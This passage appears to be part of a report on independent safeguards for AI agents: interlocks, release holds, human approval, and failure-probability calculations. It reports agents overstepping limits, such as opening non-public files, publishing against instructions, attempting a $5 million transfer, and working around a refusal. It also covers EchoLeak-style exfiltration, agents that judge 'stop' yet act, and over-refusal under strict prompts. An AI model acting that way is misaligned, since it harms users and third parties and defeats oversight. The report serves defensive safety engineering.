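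Staff who rely on AI can also lose the ability to step in. They may forget how to run equipment by hand, or miss a danger because the AI missed it. The guidance therefore recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they see and hear.

The guidance's advice on fail-safe design is that operators decide in advance how to bypass or replace the AI system, and revert to conventional automation or manual control if its output falls below a set standard. It also advises them to add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures, and to ask suppliers whether a product can work without a continuous connection to the supplier's cloud and whether its AI features can be switched off. NSA (2025), the press release from one of the American agencies involved, describes the purpose of fail-safe mechanisms as limiting the consequences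 of failures and worst-case scenarios.

This is sound advice, but it leaves the operator to decide what counts as a safety decision. A water heater's temperature looks like a matter of convenience, but it becomes a safety matter if an agent enters 165 °C instead of 65 °C. It is safer to assume that an agent may change any set point it controls to a dangerous value, and to make sure that something other than the agent responds if that happens.

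### How an interlock works

An interlock is a device or circuit that forces equipment into a safe state when a measured value passes a preset limit, whatever the controller commands. Suppose the food company has an electric water heater for washing its crates and lets the agent adjust it. The owner asks for 65 °C and the agent enters 165 °C.

1. The controller compares 165 °C with the temperature of the water and keeps the heater on.
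2. The water reaches 90 °C, the fixed limit of a second sensor that has its own wiring.
3. That sensor opens a switch in the power supply, and the heater goes off.
4. The heater stays off until somebody resets the switch by hand, although the controller is still calling for 165 °C.

The interlock can count as an independent protection layer because it passes the three textbook tests. First, it detects the heat, makes the decision and cuts the power in time. Second, it receives no instructions from the agent or the controller, so neither a mistake nor an argument can change what it does. Third, a technician can audit it by warming the sensor to 90 °C and checking that the power goes off.

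The interlock also works for causes that have nothing to do with AI. An employee might enter 165, a stranger might plant the number in an email, or the controller might fail with its output on. None of the safeguards against disclosure or false promises covers so many causes, because they depend on recognising something about the message, while the interlock only has to detect a temperature.

Independence is easy to lose, though. Suppose the controller's own sensor sticks at 40 °C about once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The controller then keeps heating because the water never seems to get hot. With an interlock that has its own sensor and fails one time in a hundred, the water overheats

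0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year

or once in 2,000 years. If the installer saved money by connecting the interlock to the controller's sensor, the interlock also reads 40 °C and never acts. Its probability of failure on demand is then 1:

0.05 × 1 = 0.05 times a year

With these invented figures, the shared sensor makes this accident a hundred times as frequent. Entering a wrong set point as a test would not reveal the problem.

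### Checks inside the agent's own system

Some designs for AI control include limit checks that resemble interlocks but are not independent of the control system. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used language models to control two small laboratory heaters. One agent proposed the power for each heater. Other agents in the same system checked whether the proposal would bring the average temperature closer to its target and whether the power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. If a proposal failed, the system prompted for another.

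After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best proposal it had. An interlock, by contrast, cuts the power at its limit every time. In one reported error, a model gave both heaters equal power and overheated the one that was already hotter. Checking the average temperature is a poor way to detect that hazard, because the average can be acceptable while one heater is too hot.

The system was also slow. On the physical heaters, each decision took 34 seconds on average and as long as 73, compared with about 12 seconds for the same kind of system in simulations. The models are old, with GPT-3.5 among them, and newer ones would probably respond faster and do the physics better. But the checks would still depend on the software that runs the agent, so one fault in that software could both produce a bad command and disable the check on it.

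The general design in Vyas and Mercangöz includes an override that hands control to a cautious backup policy or a person if no proposal passes the checks. They also suggest that language models in real plants start out as advisers. Their checks are a good way to reduce bad commands. An analyst could include them when estimating how often the cause occurs, but would need something else as the protection layer.

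### What IEC 61511 requires of separation

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. It distinguishes the control system that runs a plant from the safety system that brings the plant to a safe state. A company must keep the two separate and independent enough that the control system cannot compromise the safety function, unless it builds the control system to the same standard.

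Under the standard, a safety function should not rely on a sensor or valve whose failure would upset the control system and so create the need for that safety function. The company can make an exception only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The rule is meant for cases like the stuck sensor on the water heater.

A company can still count an ordinary control system as a protection layer, but IEC 61511 does not allow it to claim a failure probability below 0.1 for that system. The 2016 edition also requires a security risk assessment, so the company has to consider whether somebody could reach the safety system through the network.

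The food company's water heater is much smaller than a chemical plant, so nobody is likely to apply the whole standard to it. But the principle of separation is easy to apply at this scale. A thermal cut-out with its own sensor is a simple part, and the agent cannot log in to it.

### Where interlocks fall short

An interlock responds only to the hazards its designers listed. PLCBench includes two processes in which the harmful state begins before the protective logic acts. In the single tank, the harmful state began at a level of 85%, but the protective logic acted at 90%. Of the 34 runs that reached the control loop, 25 held the tank above 85% for half a minute. In the heated process, the harmful state began above 130 °C and the trip was set at 135 °C, and 20 of 36 runs did the equivalent.

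Dangerous combinations of conditions are even easier to overlook. When the mixing tank got too full, its protective logic adjusted the flows in and out but left the heater unchanged. In 19 of 34 runs, the agent kept the tank both too full and too hot. The protective logic in these tests was part of the controllers' own programs, but a separate interlock with the same thresholds would have left the same gaps. Zhou and colleagues recommend that protections cover whole hazardous regions, including dangerous combinations, and that safety mechanisms be kept off the interface through which an agent can write.

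An interlock can also cause a loss. It usually makes equipment safe by switching it off, which works for a water heater but is dangerous for a ventilator or a town's water pump. If an agent switches off such a machine by mistake, the interlock will not prevent the outage, because it is designed to turn the machine off, not to keep it running. And if false trips stop production every week, somebody will be tempted to disconnect the interlock.

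The cold store combines several of these problems. If the agent changed the store's set point from −20 °C to 5 °C, no person would be in danger, so a safety engineer might never have listed the event. An interlock that cut the power at high temperature would turn off the refrigeration and speed up the thaw. The safe state is a running compressor, so the company needs a second thermostat that starts the compressor at, say, −15 °C, regardless of the controller's setting.

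Slow warming gives people time to respond. At an illustrative rate of half a degree an hour (the real rate depends on the insulation and how full the store is), the store takes 10 hours to warm from −20 °C to −15 °C and another 10 to reach −10 °C. A separate thermometer that phones the owner at −15 °C would therefore give her about 10 hours to get there before the store reaches −10 °C. Unlike an alarm after a data leak, this one can come before the loss, so it could count as a protection layer if she answers the phone, can get there and knows how to override the controller.

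An interlock may also be reachable from the network that it protects against. Attackers tried to exploit this with the Triton malware, which security researchers described in 2017 and which targeted an industrial plant's safety controllers. In Booz Allen's tests, an agent obtained administrator rights on the robot arm and mapped its protected zones and limits of movement. An agent with those rights can change any limits that an administrator can edit, so such limits do not restrain it. A thermal cut-out with no network connection avoids the problem, as does a safety controller whose settings can be changed only after someone turns a key on the machine.

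### Limits on a device maker's server

The maker of a connected device can also limit the commands that its servers pass on from apps and assistants. It could cap the number per day, require approval for some, as Google does in Gemini, or refuse a set point outside a permitted range.

The cap would still allow a single command setting the cold store to 5 °C. A range limit addresses the harm much more directly. If the server rejects any water-heater setting above 70 °C, the agent's setting of 165 never reaches the controller, and the water doesn't have to get hot before a safeguard acts.

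But the server checks only the number in the request and doesn't measure the water as an interlock does, so it cannot stop overheating caused by a stuck sensor. It also cannot refuse a command that arrives by another route, such as the device's control panel or a direct connection on the office network. If the internet connection fails, the heater may keep working towards the last set point it received, and nobody can correct it remotely.

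The maker also chooses a range that suits all its customers. A refrigeration controller that works in both freezers and fridges has to accept everything from about −25 °C to 8 °C. The server therefore accepts a setting of 5 °C, which is normal for milk but ruins frozen fish. The customer may be able to set a narrower range, which would help as long as the agent's login cannot change it back.

| Safeguard | Water heater set to 165 °C | Freezer set to 5 °C |
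|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of commands | No protection | No protection |
| Maker's general range limit | Stops it, if the command goes through the maker's server | No protection, because 5 °C suits a fridge |
| Range that the customer has narrowed | Stops it, if the agent cannot change the range | Stops it, on the same condition |
| Interlock that cuts the power | Stops it | Makes it worse |
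| Second thermostat that starts the compressor | Does not apply | Stops it |

A range limit and an interlock work well together because they fail for different reasons. The limit depends on the maker's server and the command's route, while the interlock depends on a sensor and a switch. An analyst could reasonably multiply the two failure probabilities for a wrong set point that goes through the server, but for a stuck sensor only the interlock's failure probability applies.

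## Holding an act until it is released

A device maker's server can reject a water-heater setting of 165 °C because a range of numbers separates safe settings from dangerous ones. No such range exists for an email that makes a promise or an article about a named person, but the operator can still have the message checked before it goes out. A release hold keeps an action that is ready from having any outside effect until a person or a program releases it. Google's quarantine for outgoing mail is a simple example. Gmail's undo period, by contrast, lets the message go unless somebody objects in time.

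### Five places to stop an effect

In *Cordon* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues describe a research prototype that holds a whole task instead of a single action. They sort existing safeguards by the point at which each decides whether an effect may become lasting or visible to outsiders:

| Point of decision | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent plans | Training a model to ignore planted instructions | No concrete action exists yet |
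| When the agent calls a tool | Permission prompts and lists of allowed tools | The check covers one call, without the steps that led to it |
| While the tool runs | A sandbox, which isolates the program from the rest of the machine | It doesn't determine which results may leave |
| Before the result leaves | Data loss prevention | It can miss a paraphrase |
| After the effect | Backups and audit logs | Nobody can recall a sent message |

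A safeguard that acts early can prevent harm but has little evidence to go on, and by the time there is plenty of evidence, the harm may already have happened. In the researchers' example, an agent investigating a breakdown reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a staff channel on Slack. Each step is routine, but together they can expose the key in the channel, which a check on any one step can miss.

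### One task from start to finish

Cordon treats the task as a transaction, the database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose the food company's owner asks the agent to compare a wholesaler's delivery with the order, correct the stock record, and tell the wholesaler what was missing.

1. The agent reads the delivery file. Cordon labels the contents so that it can track whatever the agent makes from them.
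2. The agent drafts an email. Cordon records that the draft came from the file, even if the two share no wording.
3. The agent changes the stock record. Cordon writes the change to a shadow copy, so the agent sees the new figure while the rest of the company still sees the old one.
4. The agent sends the email. Cordon puts it in an outbox, along with its recipient and its origin.
5. Cordon checks the whole task against the owner's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules.

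If the task passes, Cordon updates the real record and sends the email. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the email. A rule can also hold the email until it is approved. The approval covers only that email to that recipient, for a limited time.

If the delivery file also lists customers' home addresses, Cordon treats the email as derived from private data, much as information-flow control would, and may stop a harmless message. The shadow copy works only for things Cordon can copy, mainly files and settings on the agent's machine. If the company keeps its stock record with an online accounting service, the change to that record has to wait in the outbox with the email.

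### What the evaluation found

Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 workflows in which an agent was likely to break a rule, for example by sending out a disguised secret, altering a sensitive file or deleting many files. The workflows combined nine kinds of existing safeguard with five kinds of risk, and all used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Protection | Stopped before the effect | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
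|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Imitations of existing safeguards | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Even with no misses in 45 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6.7% (3 ÷ 45). These trials were also easier than real use, because the same team designed the workflows and the system. Each workflow faced only one existing safeguard, so a company that combined several might have stopped more than 14.

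More importantly, a program can detect all five kinds of risk by checking facts such as the origin of some data, the path of a file or the number of deletions. It can't detect a false accusation or a rash promise that way, so Cordon can hold the message, but somebody has to judge it.

Cordon added a modest delay. Tasks took 25.55 seconds on average without it and 31.35 seconds, or 22.7% longer, with it when every request was approved. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks with Cordon were about a quarter shorter than those without it, so the wait must have been roughly 12 seconds per task. The delay in practice would therefore depend mostly on how quickly the reviewer responds. When the reviewer rejected risky actions, tasks were 7.5% shorter than without Cordon, but only because they ended early, so ordinary tasks wouldn't be shortened in this way.

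Holding effects did not seem to stop the agent from doing legitimate work. On selected tasks from one standard benchmark, it scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On selected tasks from a second standard benchmark, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

### When the next step needs a reply

A hold can't cover a whole task if the agent needs an outsider's response to continue. Suppose the agent has to ask a supplier whether boxes are in stock and order them if they are. The operator has to release the question before the supplier can answer it, and can hold only the order. A negotiation with ten rounds needs ten releases. The same problem arises with phone calls, login codes that arrive by text message, and a machine setting whose effect the agent has to read from a sensor.

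Some tasks can be rearranged. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. An agent could look up the available seats first, then put the cancellation and the new booking in the outbox together. Releasing the booking first would still be wise, because somebody else may take the seat in the meantime and Cordon can't make an airline reverse a cancellation.

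Looking something up can leak data, as EchoLeak's image request did. Cordon therefore blocks network access for the commands an agent runs by default. If a tool needs access, Cordon allows only listed sites. It rejects some tools whose effects it can't observe. For others, it only records that an effect has escaped its control, which helps an investigator but doesn't prevent harm.

### How well people review requests

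Holding a harmful message does not prevent the harm if the reviewer then releases it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote rules in advance. The rules were "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

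The third group wrote 140 rules, four each, so it had 35 members, who faced 35 × 7 = 245 overreaching actions. Of these, 148 went through:

148 ÷ 245 ≈ 60%

The group that reviewed every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, which implies that about 40% went through. With automated review, about 46% went through. The sample was small, and the 20-point gap could plausibly be between 8 and 32 points.

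Handbooks often assign a failure probability of 0.1 to a person's response to an alarm. On these figures, a person approving an agent's actions one by one would fail with a probability of about 0.4. The food company's owner might do better, since she has real customers to lose, but she would also have to stay careful for months.

Participants in the third group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later. A "never" rule would have blocked those actions without any further decision.

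People can also be confident and wrong. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. They often missed the faults while feeling highly confident, partly because the general checks they ran couldn't reveal those faults. The owner of the food company might likewise read a polite email, find nothing wrong with it, and never open the attachment.

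### What happens as requests multiply

Suppose the agent writes 200 emails a day and one in 2,000 is harmful (invented figures). If the owner takes 15 seconds to review each email, she spends 50 minutes a day on approvals and sees a harmful one about once every ten days. Her attention may well drift.

Direct evidence of approval fatigue is limited. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers a hypothesis for others to test, that developers review less closely as requests accumulate. In Yan's experiment, people with rules received an average of 10.9 requests and those who reviewed everything received 18.0, yet the group with rules let more through. The groups differed in other ways, so this result doesn't refute fatigue,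 but it shows that reducing the number of requests isn't enough.

There is better evidence that people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or failed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the user had approved a request that didn't show what the action would do. Damage reports leave out cases where review worked, so they can't give a failure rate, although approval can't stop any action once the user has switched it off.

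A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the reviewer can't tell from it what the script does. Staging can help because it shows the reviewer the result. In one of Cordon's test cases, a routine-looking command added data to a file that controls remote logins. This was visible in the held change but not in the command's name. For an email, the reviewer should see the actual recipients and the opened attachment. She should also be able to correct a message without rejecting it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the agent framework LangChain has this option.

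A refusal also has to apply to every way the agent could produce the same effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach. If the food company's agent still has the mailbox password, it can send the email without using the outbox.

An operator can test its reviewers by inserting messages with known errors and recording how many they catch, much as Bridges and Casarez require drills at chemical plants. The tests would also give reviewers practice at finding errors they rarely see. Few operators seem ready to do this, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

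### Whether agents know when to stop

Operators could avoid much of this work if agents reliably stopped when something was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent should do as asked. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%.

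The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do, but only 59.1% of those they should not. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

In one task, the user asked for a summary of an internal wildlife survey, then told the agent to send the main finding as an official press release to every journalist and subscriber on an outside mailing list. Gemini 3 Flash published it without pausing. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the audience had suddenly grown from colleagues to the public, though one could defend the model because the user had asked for exactly that. A hold on all publishing would avoid this dispute, because the user would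 have to confirm the release whether or not the model detected anything unusual.

The model often noticed the warning. In tasks where the warning appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it. GPT-5.4 remarked that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it anyway. In another case, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

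Stricter instructions helped some models and hurt others. A detailed instruction to check every request before acting raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1% to 62.9%. The same instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 59.1% to 51.2%, because the model began refusing far more tasks that it should have done.

### When a model's judgement doesn't control its actions

*SEAM* (2026) measures the same gap in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers showed a model the situation and asked whether to stop or proceed, then compared its answer with what the agent did on that task. Across five model settings, agents carried out between 16% and 68% of the harmful tasks for which the model had answered "stop", compared with between 75% and 95% of those for which it had answered "proceed". The judgement made a difference, but it did not reliably prevent harmful actions.

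In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three smaller open models, whose internal states researchers can read and alter. For the same situation, they asked each model whether to allow or block a forbidden action, and separately asked it to choose its next action from a list that included the forbidden one. In some cases, the model said "block" but still preferred the forbidden action when choosing.

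A simple classifier could still detect signs of the danger in the model's internal state when the model chose an action, so losing track of the danger does not explain the choice. The researchers then pushed the internal state in the direction that made the model answer "block". This reliably changed the answer but hardly affected the choice of action. At a standard strength, it had only 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of a push aimed directly at that choice. The experiment measured the models' preferences among listed actions in a simulation, so the evidence that agents really act this way comes from *SEAM* and from AISI's replays of Mythos 5.

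An agent is not an independent check on its own errors, and these experiments show that it may still take an action after correctly judging that it should not.

An outside program can at least fix the second problem by enforcing the model's answer. Added together, the counts in *SEAM* cover 2,243 harmful runs, and the model had answered "stop" in 1,861 of them:

enforcing every "stop": 1,861 ÷ 2,243 ≈ 83% prevented

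leaving it to the agent: 1,063 ÷ 2,243 ≈ 47% prevented

The program would also block every harmless task for which the model answered "stop", and an attacker who changed that answer would get past it.

*Designing for Doubt* puts the check itself outside the agent. A program intercepts each tool call, looks for missing information, and checks that earlier steps worked. For binding actions, a separate model reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, to decide whether the user has authorised that particular step. In 144 simulated scenarios with seven models, these checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let through 75% to 92% of authorised ones. Telling the agent to be careful had much less predictable results. GPT-4o completed only 4.2% of the authorised tasks with such an instruction, compared with 79.2% without it.

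That suggests a failure probability of about 0.1, though only 24 scenarios were safe, and some of the apparent misses may be cases where the agent declined without calling a tool. The separate model also reads the same conversation as the agent, so one misleading message could fool both.

### Releasing an act only if the facts still hold

Some harmful actions are based on outdated or planted information in the agent's memory, which a program may be able to check. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a release rule for such actions. In its example, an agent has to delete temporary files and send an email saying it has finished. The agent remembers that a folder is disposable and that an email address is approved. But colleagues may have started using the folder since then, or someone may have planted the address in its memory.

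SafeCommit lists the states of the world that are consistent with the evidence, and releases an action only if it would be safe in all of them. Here it would hold both the deletion and the email. It then chooses a harmless check that could show whether the action is safe, such as looking up who owns the folder or whether the address is in the staff directory. If no check helps, it postpones the action, passes it to a person or gives up.

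The guarantee has two parts:

probability of an unsafe release ≤ α + β

Here α is the chance that the program wrongly discards the true state from its list. The operator sets α in advance, using past cases with known answers. β is the chance that the true state was never on the list. The bound also assumes that the program has correct information about which actions are safe in each state.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulator with α at 5% and β at zero:

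| Method | Unsafe releases | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest state | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Apply the rule without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| Apply the rule with chosen checks | 2.6% | 97.4% |

Even one random check removed most of the danger, so a small company could gain a lot from a simple lookup before each irreversible action. Choosing the right check instead of a random one roughly halved the remaining danger. Unsafe releases rose to 10.1% when the true state was missing from the list of possible states about 10% of the time.

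The simulator contained no language model, and the researchers defined the three to six possible states in each case. A real agent would have to work out the possibilities from emails and notes, and might easily miss one. The rule suits questions such as whether an address is current or a permission has expired. It is much less useful against defamation, because an agent can't find out whether an accusation is true by checking a staff directory.

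### The cost in speed

One objection is that a hold gives up the speed and overnight work that companies use agents for. If the food company's owner has to release every email, the ones the agent writes overnight won't go out until she releases them in the morning.

The usual approach is to hold only a few kinds of action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and the sandboxed version of Claude Code can already run operations freely inside a sandbox and interrupt the user only when an operation would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Designing for Doubt* says that the operator, not the model, should decide which tools need approval.

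The experimental figures partly support the reply. Of the 541 tools in Liu and colleagues' environments, only 176 (33%) can change anything, so an operator could leave the rest without a hold if lookups can't carry data out. But in Yan's simulated day, four sensible-looking hold categories covered 13 of the 18 actions. That day was designed to contain trouble, so an ordinary day would probably need fewer interruptions.

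How many actions need to wait for approval depends on the agent's job. An agent that buys packaging could place small orders from a fixed price table on its own and need approval only for new suppliers, long contracts and unusual attachments. Reviewing ten such requests a day at a minute each would take the owner ten minutes. An agent that answers customers sends replies all day, and any of them could contain an insult or a promise. The company has to choose between reviewing most of them and accepting that some harmful ones will get through. For many complaints, an answer at eight in the morning is as good as one at three, so the delay may matter less than it seems.

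A hold can do harm when waiting is dangerous. If the cold store is warming at night and the agent tries to lower its set point, the fish may thaw before the owner wakes up. The company could let changes within a safe range take effect immediately and hold only those outside it.

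## How the cases compare, with a worked calculation

A company choosing safeguards for an agent can compare the incidents and experiments and look for what would have stopped each one.

| Case | Act | What a provider would have counted | Would a provider limit have acted? | What stopped or ended it | Could anyone undo the harm? | Best candidate for an independent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
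| EchoLeak | Copilot wrote confidential data into an image's address | One web request | No | Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it | No, once the data had left | Short destination allowlist on a proxy |
| Meta's staff forum | An agent posted bad advice and an employee followed it | One post | No | The exposure ended after almost two hours | Only by closing the access again | Separate approval for access changes |
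| OpenAI's pull request | A model published an internal result | One new item on GitHub | No | OpenAI closed the request | No, contestants had read it | Review on the only route to GitHub |
| Medicare portal | An agent opened non-public files | An unpublished number of requests | Probably not | The agency took the portal offline 88 days later | No | The data owner's access control |
| Matplotlib | An agent published an attack on a volunteer | One upload and one comment | No | The agent apologised but left the article up | Partly, by a public reply | A list of places where the agent may publish |
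| UK test runs | An agent used invented people to push malicious code | Some posts, emails and uploads | Probably not | A maintainer refused the code and AISI stopped the runs | Mostly, by removing posts and accounts | Recipient allowlist on every channel |
| AI Village | Agents sent about 300 unsolicited emails | About 21 emails a day | No | The organisers told the agents to stop | No, but each email did little harm | Recipient allowlist on the mail server |
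| Air Canada | A chatbot misstated the refund policy | One chat reply | No | A tribunal ordered compensation | Yes, with money | Answers copied from the policy page |
| Gemini at home | An assistant opened the shutters | One command | No | Google added an approval step | The shutters close again, but a burglar keeps what he took | Approval that ordinary software enforces |
| PLCBench | Agents forced simulated plants into harmful states | Typically 38 actions in GPT 5.5's successful runs | No | The control loop or protective logic, in some runs | The plants were simulated | Interlock with its own sensor |

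No provider limit would clearly have taken effect in any of the table's cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people report harm but seldom report declined payments, so any collection of incidents will miss most cases where a limit worked. The table also leaves out an incident at Meta in which an agent deleted emails, where a cap could have limited the loss.

### What the cases share and where they differ

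A single action was enough in six of the ten rows: an image request, a forum post, a pull request, an article, a chat reply and a command to shutters. The other four took more than one action, but even among these, each of AI Village's emails reached its recipient independently of the others, and PLCBench's successful agents worked under a limit of ten operations a second.

"Permitted" can mislead in two of the cases, because the service accepted an act that somebody had forbidden. OpenAI had told its model to post only to Slack, and the Medicare portal rejected several requests before the agent got in. In most of the other cases, nobody had forbidden the act in a way that a machine could enforce.

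The cases differ more in who was harmed. Meta and OpenAI exposed their own information, so they had a strong reason to prevent a repeat. Services Australia, Scott Shambaugh and the maintainer in the UK case had no say in how the agents were configured. A possible victim controls only one of the safeguards in the last column, the data owner's access control. The others depend on an operator or one of its suppliers spending money or accepting inconvenience to protect someone else.

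An alarm can come in time to help when harm develops slowly, as with a boiler left running or a warming cold store, but not when it happens quickly, as with an image request or open shutters.

A remedy exists where money can replace what was lost, as it could for Jake Moffatt. Shambaugh could only reply publicly, and some data leaks have no remedy.

In three cases, the harm also depended on another person's choice. The Meta employee followed the bad advice and Moffatt bought the tickets, but the maintainer in the UK case refused the code. Three cases are far too few to calculate a failure probability. Still, such a person gives the operator an extra chance to avoid harm, which was missing in the EchoLeak and shutters cases. That chance is better if the person has some reason to be suspicious, which Moffatt did not have.

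### Two scenarios for one agent

Suppose the food company's agent makes ten serious payment errors a year, each of which would take the card over its cap. Ten times a year, it also attaches a confidential file to an email for the wrong recipient. The owner must approve every payment and every email with an attachment, but misses half the errors. These inputs and those in the rest of the calculation are invented, although the miss rate is close to the roughly 40% implied by Yan's experiment. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* recommends this kind of approval before irreversible actions, partly to prevent the disclosure of sensitive data.

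The card cap fails one time in a hundred, mainly through mistakes in its settings. For overpayments, the product rule gives

10 errors a year × 0.5 (approval) × 0.01 (card cap) = 0.05 a year

or one overpayment in 20 years. For the misdirected file, the cap and the email quota are both in place and working, but neither can stop a single email, so each has a failure probability of 1:

10 errors a year × 0.5 (approval) × 1 (card cap) × 1 (email quota) = 5 a year

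The same agent with the same owner and the same accounts is well protected against one accident and has the other every ten weeks or so. If the company adds a recipient allowlist that fails one time in ten, the result is

5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year

or one disclosure every two years. That is a large improvement, and still ten times the frequency of overpayments.

The allowlist's failure probability may be higher than 0.1 for this company. An allowlist blocks a misdirected email only if the wrong address is not on it, and an agent that deals with six wholesalers may well confuse one with another. If half of the wrong recipients are on the list, the failure probability is 0.5 and the company has 2.5 disclosures a year.

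The overpayment figure has a flaw of a different kind, which Bridges and colleagues describe for chemical plants. When accidents test a safeguard much more often than the staff do, the plain product overstates the frequency. Five wrong payments a year get past the owner and reach the cap, but suppose that the company checks the cap only once a year. An average failure probability of 0.01 then means that the cap breaks

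2 × 0.01 ÷ 1 year = 0.02 times a year

because a cap that breaks at a random moment stays broken for half a year on average before the check. If the company notices the first overpayment and repairs the cap, it can't have more than about 0.02 such accidents a year, or one in 50 years. The plain product also counts the repeat overpayments that would follow if nobody noticed. The correction doesn't apply to the owner's approval, since a person who misses one email may catch the next.

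### When two safeguards fail together

The company might try to do better by training the owner until she misses only one wrong attachment in ten and adding a filter that also misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so ten errors a year lead to an average of 0.1 disclosures a year.

Now suppose that 20% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats both at once. A simple approximation adds the shared failures to the chance that both fail separately:

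0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 ≈ 0.026

The company then has about 0.26 disclosures a year, or one every four years instead of one every ten. More layers with the same weakness hardly help:

| Layers, each failing one time in ten | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 20% of failures have one common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.020 |

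The last column never falls below 0.02, because adding layers doesn't remove the shared part. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the same ten layers to show both extremes. With perfect correlation, ten safeguards are no better than one, and the probability that they fail is 0.1. The paper also compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe, most of them training methods, against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these conditions. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover allowlists or card caps, but it gives reason to doubt that two safeguards built on language models are independent.

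A realistic common cause at the food company would be the agent's own summary. The agent means to send the supplier a price list but attaches the customer list, and describes the email in the outbox as "price list, no personal data". The filter uses this summary to decide whether the email is sensitive. The owner reads the same summary, sees nothing unusual and releases the email. Both safeguards would fail in this way nearly every time the agent was wrong about which file it had attached, so 20% could be much too low for this kind of error.

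*Law at the Speed of AI* recommends spreading safeguards over different mechanisms, models and organisations. It cites evidence that AI agents can collude and that models can favour their own output, either of which could make several AI checks fail together. The advice is good, but two models from two companies would not help here if both received the same false summary. They also need separate information, which means checking the attachment itself.

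Independence can also disappear after the company has checked it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three methods of safety analysis to a coding agent at an imagined AI laboratory. It finds that everyday variation in how people work can slowly erode the independence of safeguards. For example, the food company's owner might begin by opening every attachment but, after a busy December, read only the summaries, without anyone changing a setting or recording a decision.

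*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) objects more broadly that engineers can't understand failures in a complex system by dividing it into components, because some failures come from how the components interact. The summary is a fair example. The filter and the owner would each pass a test that used accurate summaries, so the company would have to test the whole path by planting a wrong attachment with a misleading summary.

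### Where the failure rates would come from

An operator can measure some of the inputs. If an allowlist blocks all of 30 independent test messages, its true failure probability could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1. Supporting a claim of 0.01 takes about 300 such tests with no failures, which is an afternoon's work with a script. Sending all 300 messages to one unlisted address would count as little more than one test, so the operator has to vary the addresses and channels.

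The number of errors a year is harder to estimate because it depends on the model, the instructions and the mix of tasks, and a company may change all three within months. Bridges and colleagues warn that even 20 years of records at a chemical plant may be too few to justify claiming that its equipment is better than the published figures.

Published attempts to put numbers on AI systems mostly fill this gap with figures borrowed from other sources. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) applies layer of protection analysis to people and AI working together in a plant, and compares the result with a Bayesian network, a model that can represent how one failure makes another more likely. It takes its rates of AI failure from an equipment reliability database and expert knowledge. These include failures of sensors, power supplies and network links, which engineers have counted for decades,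 but nobody has a comparable database of how often agents attach the wrong file.

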